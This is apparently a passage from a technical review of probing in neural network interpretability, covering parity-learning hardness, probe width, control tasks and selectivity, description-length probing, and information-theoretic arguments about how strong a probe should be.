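where the last factor is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise. If bit $i$ is one of the six, $y\,x_i$ is the product of the other five, because $x_i^2 = 1$. If not, it is a product of seven bits. Whether the unit is active correlates slightly more strongly with a product of five bits than with a product of seven. Barak and colleagues call this difference the *Fourier gap*. For the parity of $k$ bits it is of the order of $d^{-(k-1)/2}$, which here is $10^{-7.5}$. The random error in an average over $n$ examples is about $1/\sqrt n$, so detecting the gap takes on the order of $d^{k-1} = 10^{15}$ examples.

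Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, proved a lower bound that covers many gradient methods. Let a network have $r$ parameters, and let training take $T$ steps with gradients accurate to within $\tau$. If

$$\frac{rT}{\tau^2\delta} \le \frac12\binom dk,$$

then for some set of $k$ bits, all $T$ steps are independent of the target with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For the six-unit probe, $\tau = 0.01$ and $\delta = 1/2$, this can last for 5.7 million steps. Achieving that precision takes roughly 10,000 examples per step. The proof allows the errors in the gradients to be as unhelpful as possible within the range $\tau$, so ordinary training might do better.

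Other methods can avoid the bound. If the labels contain no errors, parity is a system of linear equations modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves it with slightly more than 1,000 examples. Even a small rate of random label errors makes this method fail, and Barak and colleagues report that computer scientists believe any algorithm needs on the order of $d^{ck}$ steps to solve the noisy problem, for some constant $c$.

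The bound also shows only that *some* parity is hard for a given training procedure, since a procedure could have the answer for one particular parity built in. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* addresses this gap with hardness results for a single fixed parity and ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

In experiments, networks do learn small parities. Barak and colleagues used 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which $k$ = 2, 3 or 4 were relevant, and drew fresh examples at every step. They tried 15 network configurations, including two-layer ReLU networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units. In every combination of settings, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at the best of four learning rates. Networks with only $k$ hidden units, the minimum needed to represent the parity, were less reliable and met this standard only with batches of 16 or more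 examples.

Accuracy usually stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. In a million runs, none succeeded very early, so the networks were not just guessing until they got lucky. The weights on the relevant bits were already growing during the plateau, but a researcher who stopped training there would have seen no sign of this in the accuracy.

### Width as a search for lucky units

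Edelman and colleagues then tested how width and the amount of data trade off when the training set is fixed. They trained about 200,000 two-layer ReLU networks to compute the parity of three or four bits out of 50 to 300. Widths ranged from 10 to 100,000 units and training sets from 100 to a million examples, with 50 runs per setting. A run succeeded if it reached a test error of at most 10% within 100,000 steps. More data sometimes lowered the success rate. Within statistical error, more width never lowered it, and for some training sets more width raised it from 0% to 100%.

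Their explanation is that training searches in parallel across hidden units. Suppose each hidden unit starts with non-zero weights on only $s$ randomly chosen bits. These include all $k$ relevant bits with probability about $(s/d)^k$. A unit that has them all only has to separate them from the rest of its $s$ inputs, so it needs about $s^{k-1}$ examples instead of $d^{k-1}$. A wider network is more likely to contain such a unit. In Edelman and colleagues' theorem for even $k$, a width that does not depend on $d$ requires about $d^{k+1}$ examples, while a width of order $d^k$ requires only about $d^2 \log d$.

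They also tested the explanation directly. They trained a network of 100 units on the parity of five of 50 input bits, kept the five units with the largest final weights, reset their weights to their starting values and trained them alone. These units learned the parity quickly, but most sets of five units with new random starting weights did not. The five-unit network could represent the parity in both cases, but whether it learned to do so depended on its starting weights.

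Width also simplifies training. If the hidden layer stays fixed and training adjusts only the output weights, the problem is convex for the usual losses, so it has no bad local minima. This makes the labels easier to fit, but it is not enough to learn sparse parity. Edelman and colleagues cite a result that any method with fixed features needs on the order of $d^k$ examples, so training has to change the hidden weights too.

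Singh and colleagues connect these results through effective width. Under their assumptions, a parity can be detected in the gradients only when the effective width times the number of fresh examples reaches about $d^{k-1}$. For six bits among 1,000, an effective width of 1,000 would still require about $10^{12}$ examples. Their experiments were much smaller, with three relevant bits among at most 11. Increasing the effective width kept speeding up the fit to the training data, but beyond some point it no longer reduced the time to good test accuracy. Singh and colleagues suggest that the output weights then fit the training set so quickly that little error remains to train the hidden layer.

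The rule that width helps has other exceptions. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that extra units can slow convergence when the target is a single ReLU unit. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) constructs a bad local minimum that persists at every width, though only for two-dimensional inputs and positive output weights. Using fresh data, Barak and colleagues found that the time to learn a parity stopped improving at large widths.

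### Simple functions first

Most functions of a few directions are much easier to learn than parity. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) studies targets that depend on a few unknown directions of a Gaussian input. A two-layer network trained one layer at a time learns a generic target of this kind with about $d$ examples and $d^2$ computation, up to logarithmic factors. This requires many training steps on the hidden layer.

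Training can learn a parity when few bits are relevant. By the $d^{k-1}$ estimate, an XOR of two bits among 4,096 takes on the order of 4,000 examples, whereas an XOR of three takes about 17 million. The task is easier when the bits are unbalanced. If one bit of a two-bit XOR has the same value in 90% of sentences, the other bit alone predicts the XOR with 90% accuracy, which gives training a strong signal. Because long parities are harder to learn, there is another reason, besides noisy encoding, to worry more about short XORs.

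Gradient training also tends to learn smooth functions before ones that oscillate. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) found that ReLU networks learn low frequencies first, even though they can approximate arbitrary functions. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, explain this for very wide networks, whose hidden weights barely move during training. Such a network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features, so its error splits into components that shrink independently. After $t$ steps with step size $\eta$, the fraction of component $i$ that remains is about

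$$(1 - \eta\lambda_i)^t,$$

where $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the features respond to that component. If $\lambda_i$ is a thousand times smaller, learning takes about a thousand times longer. Cao and colleagues proved that for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the smoother components, which are polynomials of lower degree, have the larger $\lambda_i$.

In the earlier example, a model stores the numbers from 0 to 99 along a line. A probe with 98 hidden units can represent whether the number is odd, but this function completes about 50 cycles along the line, so gradient training may be very slow to find it. If the model instead placed odd and even numbers on opposite sides of a surface, the same property would be easy to learn. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* likewise found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface of complex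 shape. How easily a probe learns a property thus depends on how the activations are arranged as well as on the property itself.

Researchers don't agree on one definition of "simple". The review *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists definitions based on frequency, the number of linear pieces in the decision boundary, the number of parameters needed and the length of the shortest description.

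The preference also depends on the training method and the amount of data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes how, in two-layer linear networks, ordinary gradient descent from small weights learns the strongest patterns first, while an idealised version of the newer optimiser Muon learns all of them at the same speed. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue that networks move from simple features to complex ones only when there is enough data for the better predictions to justify the extra complexity. A probe trained on a small dataset may therefore learn a shortcut, such as the topic of a sentence, even if the activation contains the property the researcher is looking for.

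### What a failed probe can mean

Before concluding from an MLP probe's failure that the information is absent, which is conclusion (b), a researcher has to consider several other explanations:

- The probe is too narrow to represent the rule.
- There are too few examples for the probe to learn the rule.
- The learning rate, starting weights or batch size was unsuitable, or training ended during a plateau.
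- The probe learned a simpler property that goes with the label in the training data but not in the test data.
- The test activations come from a different kind of text, which adds an error that the three-part formula leaves out.

Training accuracy can help tell these apart. If it is low, the probe was too narrow or the optimiser failed, unless the activations don't determine the labels. Paren used this check on transformers trained to compute parities. With a fixed number of steps, larger training sets sometimes led to lower test accuracy. Training accuracy was low as well, so Paren attributed the drop to slow optimisation.

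High training accuracy is harder to interpret. If a probe memorises its training set but scores at chance on new examples, the labels may be a parity that was too hard to learn, or they may be random. In some runs by Edelman and colleagues, test error fell only long after training error had, a pattern known as *grokking*. Longer training can therefore reveal that the information was there, but continued failure doesn't show that it is absent.

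A positive control gives better evidence. The researcher can train the same kind of probe, on the same activations and with the same number of examples, to predict something the activations are known to determine, such as the XOR of two properties that linear probes can read. If the probe fails on the control too, its failure on the target property is little evidence that the activations lack that property. If it succeeds on the control, it becomes more plausible that they lack the target property, but only if that property is no harder to learn than the control. In the example with 1,000 bits, a probe might learn the XOR of two bits from a few thousand examples and still score at chance on the parity of six, even though the activation contains every bit.

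## What happens in experiments when the probe is made wider or narrower?

Positive controls help researchers interpret a probe's failure, and control tasks help them interpret its success. A control task measures how well the same kind of probe does on random labels, which it can only memorise. In the most thorough experiments, which use part-of-speech tagging, widening the hidden layer from 50 to 1,000 units hardly affects accuracy on the real labels but strongly affects accuracy on the random ones.

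### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang built their control task by assigning each distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random. If "cat" was assigned the adverb tag, it kept that tag in every sentence. They drew the tags in proportion to their frequency in real text, so that the control task had a similar mix of labels to real part-of-speech tagging. A word's random tag has nothing to do with its grammar, so the probe has to identify the word from its activation and memorise its tag. The tags are the same in training and testing, so this also works on new sentences, except for words that never occurred in training.

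They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Their probes read 1,024-entry activations from the first recurrent layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained on about 950,000 words. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The rank-10 linear probe computes all 45 scores from only ten weighted sums of the activation.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
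|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, narrow | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The wide MLP beat the narrow one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 12.2 points on the random ones. The wide MLP may have memorised the real tags or learned a general rule for them, and its accuracy alone can't show which. The linear probes have a similar problem, since 71% accuracy on random tags also takes a lot of memorising.

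Parameter counts do not explain why the narrow MLP memorised more than the linear probe, which has 45 × 1,025 = 46,125 parameters. Hewitt and Liang give the narrow MLP's width as 10 in their results table but as 45 in the text. A width of 10 would give it 10,745 parameters, less than a quarter as many as the linear probe. A width of 45 would give it 48,195, only about 4% more than the linear probe, yet it scored more than nine points higher on the random tags.

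Like narrowing the hidden layer, training on fewer sentences made the MLP more selective in part-of-speech tagging. So did weight decay, which penalises large weights. Dropout, which switches off random inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular method at the time but did not help. With 40% dropout, the wide MLP's accuracy on random tags rose slightly, to 93.4%.

The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns, but it often labelled singular proper nouns ending in "-s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP combines separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun". If so, the probe is doing some of the computation itself, as in the XOR example. But a linear probe can also represent "plural and proper", so the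 difference can't lie only in what the two probes can represent.

### A task where the hidden layer helps

MLPs had a clearer advantage at predicting *dependency edges*. In a dependency tree, each word points to the word it depends on, so in "the cat slept", "cat" points to "slept". The probe compares a word's activation $h_i$ with the activation $h_j$ of every word in the sentence and predicts which word it points to. Hewitt and Liang replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, whose score $h_j^\top A h_i$ is a weighted sum of products of an entry of $h_j$ and an entry of $h_i$. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

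The bilinear probe reached 89.0% on real edges and 82.4% on the control. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units reached 92.3% and 93.0%, so it learned the random rules slightly better than the real syntax. With a second hidden layer of the same width, it reached 93.9% and 92.0%.

Hewitt and Liang then chose settings that improved selectivity. The bilinear probe now scored 91.0% on real edges, the MLP with one hidden layer 90.5%, and an MLP with two hidden layers of 50 units 92.8%. They conclude that a bilinear function can't extract some of the syntactic information. The evidence for this is modest, because the MLP with one hidden layer no longer beat the bilinear probe, and the MLP with two hidden layers also scored higher on the control, at 89.8% against the bilinear probe's 83.1%.

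### Measuring the cost of the labels

Accuracy doesn't measure how hard it was for a probe to learn the labels. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure that includes this. Suppose Alice knows the activations and their labels, Bob knows only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, Alice could send each label in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives that label. This is 0.15 bits when $p$ is 0.9 and 3.3 bits when $p$ is 0.1. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice must also use bits to convey it. The *description length* is the total number of bits.

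Voita and Titov calculated it in two ways. The *variational code* charges for the probe's weights directly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a probability distribution $\alpha$ over weights, and training finds a second distribution $\beta$ that minimises

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha)}_{\text{weights}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\beta}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{p_w(y_i \mid x_i)}\right]}_{\text{labels}}.$$

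The first term measures how far $\beta$ departs from $\alpha$ and is the number of bits Alice needs to send the weights. A weight that can vary a lot without harming the predictions takes few bits, because Alice needn't specify it precisely. The second term is the expected number of bits she needs to send the labels.

The *online code* never sends the weights. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at $\log_2 45 \approx 5.5$ bits each for the 45 tags. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses the probe to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue in this way, with blocks that roughly double in size, until Bob has all the labels. The total is

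$$|B_1|\log_2 K \;+\; \sum_{j=2}^{S}\;\sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{j-1}(y_i \mid x_i)},$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $B_1, \dots, B_S$ are the blocks, $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block, and $p_{j-1}$ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first $j-1$ blocks. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code, because it predicts the later blocks well.

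Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's data while systematically varying the width. These are their results for an MLP with one hidden layer on ELMo's first recurrent layer:

| Hidden units | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 88 | 477 |
| 500 | 97.5 | 91.6 | 88 | 516 |
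| 250 | 97.5 | 89.9 | 87 | 574 |
| 100 | 97.6 | 86.4 | 87 | 683 |
| 50 | 97.6 | 82.0 | 90 | 790 |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of parameters falls from 1,070,045 to 53,545. Accuracy on the real tags shows no trend, and the code for them stays at roughly 0.1 bits per word. Their variational code is 82 kilobits at every width. Fifty units are therefore enough for whatever rule these probes use for real parts of speech.

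The sweep also helps determine the width of Hewitt and Liang's narrow MLP. Going from 100 units to 50 lowered accuracy on random tags by 4.4 points, so the narrow MLP's score of 80.6% is about what one would expect from 45 units and surprisingly high for 10.

Voita and Titov say that description length, unlike accuracy, is stable across probe settings. This is right for the real tags, but the online code for the random tags grew by two thirds as the probe narrowed, because a narrow probe can't store as many of them. The real tags still had the shorter code at every width, whereas the task with the higher accuracy could change with width. On ELMo's embedding layer, where a word has the same activation in every sentence, the MLP with 1,000 units scored 96.8% on random tags and 93.7% on real ones. With 50 units, it scored 92.7% on random tags and 93.7% on real ones.

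The variational code also shows how much width each task uses, since its training method removes units that take more bits to encode than they save. A probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones.

A short description length does not show that the network computed the property. The two-unit XOR probe can learn its simple rule from fairly few examples, so its code would be short even if the network had only encoded the two bits separately. Its selectivity would also be high, because two hidden units can memorise few random labels. Both measures distinguish learning a simple rule from memorising many cases, but neither shows whether the network or the probe applied the rule.

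### Probing an untrained network

Another check is to train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman did this in 2018 with BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence in both directions. According to Hewitt and Liang, probes recovered parts of speech almost as accurately from untrained BiLSTMs as from trained ones, and the trained networks had a clear advantage only when the probes had less training data.

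An untrained network can do so well because it mixes information about a word with information about its neighbours without destroying either, so a probe with enough labelled examples can learn the task from the mixture. The injectivity theorem implies that a wide enough probe can decode from a network with random weights whatever it can decode from a trained one. For part-of-speech tagging, a probe with 1,000 units is wide enough in practice. Hewitt and Liang's MLP of that size scored 97.1% on an untrained BiLSTM and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer.

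On the control task, both probes were more selective with ELMo's second layer than with the untrained network. The MLP's selectivity was 8.8 points compared with 1.6, and the linear probe's was 31.4 compared with 20.6. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer rely less on recognising individual words, so their accuracy must come from something that ELMo learned.

For dependency edges, the MLP beat the bilinear probe by 2.8 points on ELMo's first layer, 5.0 on its second, and 6.6 on the untrained network. For part-of-speech tagging, the MLP's advantage over the linear probe was also largest on the untrained network. At least some of the hidden layer's benefit therefore comes from what the probe itself learns, rather than from non-linear structure that ELMo learned in training.

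Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings, replaced all the weights above them with random matrices, and compared description lengths on seven tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, first-layer accuracy was only two points higher for the trained network than for the random one (97.8% against 95.7%), but the trained network's online code was much shorter (192 kilobits against 294). The trained network usually had the shorter code. An exception was coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), where the random network's variational code for the second layer was slightly shorter (54.3 kilobits against 56.8).

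In both of these experiments, only the upper part of the network was random, and the word representations below it came from a trained ELMo. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, instead reset all the parameters of GPT-2, an early transformer language model. An MLP probe with 512 hidden units then tagged only 47.9% of words correctly, against 94.0% with the trained model. The setups differ in other ways too, but losing the trained word representations probably explains much of the drop. Comparison with a fully random network measures the effect of all the training, including that of the word representations, whereas comparison with the ELMo baselines measures only what training the upper layers adds.

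### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising a probe for memorising. Tagging a text requires knowing which tags each word can take, and much of this is arbitrary in any language, so a probe that has memorised the usual tags of thousands of words has learned part of the task. This objection is strong if the aim is to measure how much information the activations contain about parts of speech. It is weaker if the aim is to find out whether the network groups words by part of speech, because a memorising probe would succeed even if the network grouped them in some other way.

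A second difficulty is that accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as the probe. Li and colleagues found this when two checks of a new method gave conflicting results. The method inserts trained vectors before the sentence so that GPT-2 itself predicts the label. On a GPT-2 with random weights, it scored lower than the ordinary probes, which suggested that it learned little of the task by itself. But on the trained GPT-2, it reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, more than any ordinary probe, which made it look the least selective.

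They then ran the control task on the random GPT-2. The MLP's accuracy on random tags fell from 69.6% to 45.7%, and the linear probe's from 48.8% to 35.8%. If the control task measured only the probe's capacity, these numbers should have stayed the same. A probe can memorise a tag for each word only if it can recognise the word, and trained activations made words easier to recognise.

The activations also affected Hewitt and Liang's results, though in a different direction. Their MLP reached 95.5% accuracy on random tags with the untrained BiLSTM, 92.8% with ELMo's first layer and 88.2% with its second. The untrained BiLSTM took trained word representations as its input and seems to have preserved word identity better than ELMo's trained layers. Researchers can therefore use selectivity to compare probes on the same activations, but a difference in selectivity between two layers may only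 mean that words are easier to recognise in one of them.

### When the control has nothing to memorise

In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), Nadaf trained MLP probes with 1,024 hidden units on six language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for 12 tasks such as giving a country's capital or an object's usual colour. A test case counted as correct if the right answer was among the probe's ten highest-scoring answers. For object colours, the probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88, which would normally suggest that the colour is decodable. But control probes trained on shuffled colours scored between 0.88 and 0.99, so Nadaf rejected the result as a false positive for all six models.

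Nadaf attributes the result to the small number of colours, which means that a probe that always lists the most common ones is usually right. The width of 1,024 has little to do with this. None of the test objects appeared in training, so memorising the colours of training objects could not help, and a narrow or linear probe could have passed the top-ten test in the same way. A baseline that ignores the activations and always lists the ten most common colours would also have revealed the problem.

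The same control supported a positive result in one version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, where the MLP found a word's first letter with a score of 0.91, against 0.35 on shuffled labels. The *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output layer to earlier activations, scored 0.08. Nadaf concludes that the model encodes the letter non-linearly. However, the only other decoder in this comparison was a version of the logit lens that rescales and shifts each entry of the activation separately. A trained linear probe can learn any weighted combination of the entries, so it might have found the letter too.

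In other recent controls, memorising the training labels also doesn't help the probe at test time. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studied small networks trained on tasks such as parity and balanced brackets, and shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs. For parity, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, where guessing gives 50%, while the real probes reached almost 100%. This result rules out certain errors in the experiment, such as test labels leaking into training. It does not show that the probe has little capacity to memorise, because a probe that had memorised every training label would still score at chance on new inputs. Hewitt and Liang's control can measure memorisation because each word keeps its random tag from training to testing.

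### Linear and MLP probes on newer models

Li and Subramani used word-based control tasks with their linear and 64-unit MLP probes. They compared the probes by subtracting the linear probe's selectivity from the MLP's. A negative difference means only that the hidden layer helped more with the random labels than with the real ones. Li and Subramani go too far in interpreting it as a sign that the MLP's extra capacity captures spurious correlations. For part-of-speech tagging in ELMo, the difference is 4.5 − 26.0 = −21.5 points, although the MLP was slightly more accurate on the real tags.

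Most other recent comparisons use one MLP width and vary something else. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* used an MLP with 128 hidden units. This MLP usually scored lower than the linear probe on the first dataset, which has 565 examples, but scored higher on the second, which has 15,384. The MLP's macro-F1 (a score that gives every class equal weight) minus the linear probe's ranged from −0.024 to +0.012 on the first dataset and from +0.007 to +0.032 on the second. The second dataset uses each of 3,846 mathematics questions four times with the same label, so it is effectively smaller than its example count. When the probe's input came only from the question, those four examples also had identical activations.

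More data may explain the change, but an MLP can also outperform a linear probe on a small dataset. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of how models use their written reasoning, used 2,000 examples. It first compressed the activations from 10,752 entries to 128, and its MLP had 256 hidden units. On a task with three classes, the MLP scored about seven points higher than the linear probe at most layers, with a best score of 75.3%. On another task, both probes reached about 80%. Both tasks had the same number of examples, so the difference must come from the labels and how the activations encode them.

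Large differences in size can have small effects, too. For a network layer where both probes worked well, *Refit the Probe* reports 0.961 for the linear probe and 0.969 for one with a hidden layer. In networks trained with a different kind of supervision, adding the hidden layer made the result worse, in one case lowering it from 0.572 to 0.517. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) compared a linear probe of 4,097 parameters with a 256-unit MLP of 1,049,089 on the same activations from the language model Qwen3.5-9B. The MLP had the highest F1 score for both of the paper's targets but was not the best on every measure of how well a probe ranks the examples.

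*What are They Thinking?* (2026) varies the size of the probe across several models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. It also trains control probes on random labels and on random activations.

Which layer the probe reads can matter more than any of this. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* compared a linear probe with an MLP that had two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units. The probes were trained to identify the spatial relation in a caption, such as "on" or "beneath", and then tested on captions in which that relation had been changed. Near the input of the image-and-text model CLIP, the MLP's accuracy was 0.214 above chance and the linear probe's was 0.045, but at the last layer the figures were 0.086 and 0.066. When both were given word counts instead of activations, the linear probe did better, at 0.359 above chance against 0.218. The MLP's advantage near the input suggests that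 it was computing the relation from information about the individual words.

*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* gives a clearer example of a probe computing something that the network has not. One of its models, PatchTST, forecasts a time series after cutting it into pieces of 16 points. The first activation of each piece is a linear function of those points, so the network has not yet computed anything non-linear. The probes predicted which quarter of the range of variances each piece falls into, so guessing would score 25%. On four datasets, linear probes scored between 34% and 42% on this first activation, and MLP probes with 128 hidden units scored between 95% and 99%.

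The MLP probe must have computed the variance itself. This is plausible at a width of 128, because the variance of 16 points is an average of 16 squares, and the earlier construction approximates each square on a bounded interval with eight ReLU units. After the network's first feed-forward layer, the linear probe's accuracy rose by up to 34.5 percentage points, while the MLP probe's changed by less than one. The linear probe therefore shows where the network makes the variance easy to read. The MLP probe doesn't show this, because it can compute the variance from the raw points at any stage.

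The study's random-label control stayed at about 25% throughout and did not reveal this. The labels were drawn separately for each piece, so the probe had nothing to memorise. A control with repeated labels, like Hewitt and Liang's, would have measured how much the MLP could memorise, but the MLP could compute a variance without memorising anything.

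## Should a probe be as strong as possible or deliberately limited?

Much of the dispute over probe strength comes from researchers having different aims. An MLP probe that computes the variance of 16 raw points does a computation the network had not yet done. This is a fault if the researcher wants to know what the network has computed, but it is appropriate if they want to know how much the activation reveals about the variance.

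### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues start from the premise that probing should measure the mutual information between the activation $X$ and the label $Y$,

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. We can't compute $H(Y \mid X)$ directly because we don't know the true probabilities $p(y \mid x)$. But a probe supplies probabilities $q(y \mid x)$ of its own, and its average cross-entropy loss on new examples is

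$$H_q(Y \mid X) = \mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{1}{q(Y \mid X)}\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{1}{p(Y \mid X)}\right]}_{H(Y \mid X)} + \underbrace{\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{p(Y \mid X)}{q(Y \mid X)}\right]}_{\text{KL divergence}}.$$

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the probe's probabilities from the true ones. It is never negative, so

$$I(X;Y) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid X).$$

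For English parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues estimated $H(Y)$ at 3.61 bits, and their best probe on the language model BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits. The activations therefore carry at least about 3.38 bits about the tag. A worse probe with a loss of 0.5 bits would show only that they carry at least 3.11. Both lower bounds would be true, but the better probe gives a tighter one, so there is no reason to limit the probe.

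The conclusion follows from the premise. Pimentel and colleagues also use this argument to answer Hewitt and Liang's question of whether a representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has merely learned the task. They call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn to predict the label from the activation only if the activation carries information about the label. They advise choosing the probe that performs best, which may not be the largest.

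By universality, wide enough probes can bring the bound as close to the mutual information as desired if the true probabilities are continuous and positive on a bounded region of activations. Their logarithms are then continuous too, so some two-layer network has scores within $\varepsilon$ of all of them. Converting the scores to probabilities that sum to 1 adds at most another $\varepsilon$ of error, so the KL divergence is at most $2\varepsilon$ (in natural logarithms).

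This step fails when the width is fixed. In the earlier example, the label is whether the squared length of a Gaussian activation with 4,096 entries exceeds its median. The activation determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A 64-unit probe uses at most 64 directions of the activation, and by the same normal approximation as before, these carry only about 0.007 bits about the label. Even the best 64-unit probe therefore gives a lower bound of about 0.007 bits, which is correct but so far below 1 bit that it is almost useless.

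### What a perfect probe would measure

Pimentel and colleagues then prove a result that undermines their own programme. Let $S$ be the text and $X = r(S)$ the activations that the network computes from it. By the data-processing inequality, applying a function to a variable can't increase its information about anything else. If different texts always have different activations, there is also an inverse function $r^{-1}$ that recovers the text, and applying the inequality twice gives

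$$I(S;Y) \;\ge\; I(r(S);Y) \;\ge\; I(r^{-1}(r(S));Y) = I(S;Y).$$

All the terms must be equal, so the activations carry exactly as much information about the label as the text does. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different texts produce different activations, arguing that a collision is extremely unlikely. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved this property, called injectivity, for decoder-only transformers under certain conditions, where $S$ is the text up to the activation's position.

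A perfect probe would thus give the same number for every layer of the network, and for a network with random weights. It would measure how strongly the text determines the label, which is a fact about language. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that future work should focus on how easy the information is to extract. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves a similar result for methods that match a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm. If the matching function can be any non-linear function, then under mild conditions any algorithm can be matched to any network.

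Real probes do find differences between layers. If the mutual information is the same in layers A and B, the difference between the two probes' losses is

$$H_{q_A} - H_{q_B} = \mathrm{KL}_A - \mathrm{KL}_B.$$

When researchers compare layers, only the KL terms in the measurement depend on the layer, and the argument for the strongest probe treats those terms as error.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, use the same decomposition to defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction. A low loss can mean that the mutual information is high or that the KL divergence is low, and they interpret a low KL divergence as the probe having learned the task. For activations that determine the text, only the KL divergence can vary. But a low KL divergence isn't due to the probe alone, since the same probe may approximate the true probabilities closely from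 one layer's activations and badly from another's.

Zhu and Rudzicz recommend comparing the loss with a control, and they argue that Hewitt and Liang's random labels and a control by Pimentel and colleagues are nearly equivalent. They trained MLP probes on BERT with more than 10,000 settings and ranked them by both criteria. The rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this high agreement because measuring the same control by accuracy and by loss gave correlations about as low (0.06 to 0.18). Correlations this small are weak evidence that the two controls would select the same probes.

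### Estimates below zero

The rival control replaces each activation with a simpler representation. Pimentel and colleagues used fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. They defined the *gain* as the information about the probed property in BERT's activation minus that in the fastText vector. The true gain can't be negative, because BERT's activation determines the word and the word determines its fastText vector.

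For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs with different settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The estimated gain for parts of speech was still negative in six of eleven languages. In Turkish, the loss was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText, so the estimated gain was −0.13 bits. The estimated gain equals the true gain plus the fastText probe's KL divergence minus the BERT probe's. Since the true gain can't be negative, the BERT probe's KL divergence must have been at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's, apart from sampling error in the test set.

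Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to finite training sets, because a probe trained on one may not learn to recover the word from BERT's activation. Training set size can't be the only factor, since the gain was positive in Marathi with 2,997 training words and negative in Finnish with 162,584. Labelling the grammatical relation between two words depends more on context. For this task, the estimated gain was positive in every language but never more than about 12% of the label's uncertainty.

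Each loss gives a valid lower bound on the information in a representation, but the difference between two lower bounds does not bound the difference in information. A researcher comparing two representations can therefore be wrong about which carries more information, even with the strongest probes available.

### Information that a limited probe can use

One option is to make the probe's limits part of the quantity being measured. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encrypted messages to show why mutual information, which ignores those limits, can mislead. An encrypted message and its decrypted version have the same mutual information with an opponent's plans, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But anyone with realistic computing power learns far more from the decrypted version.

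Their definition starts with a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed probes, which must include probes that ignore the activation. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest loss that its members can approach,

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal V}\; \mathbb E\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{q(Y \mid X)}\right],$$

and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the same quantity for members that ignore the activation. The *usable information*, or $\mathcal V$-information, is

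$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

It is never negative, and it is zero if the activation and the label are independent. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible probe, it equals the mutual information.

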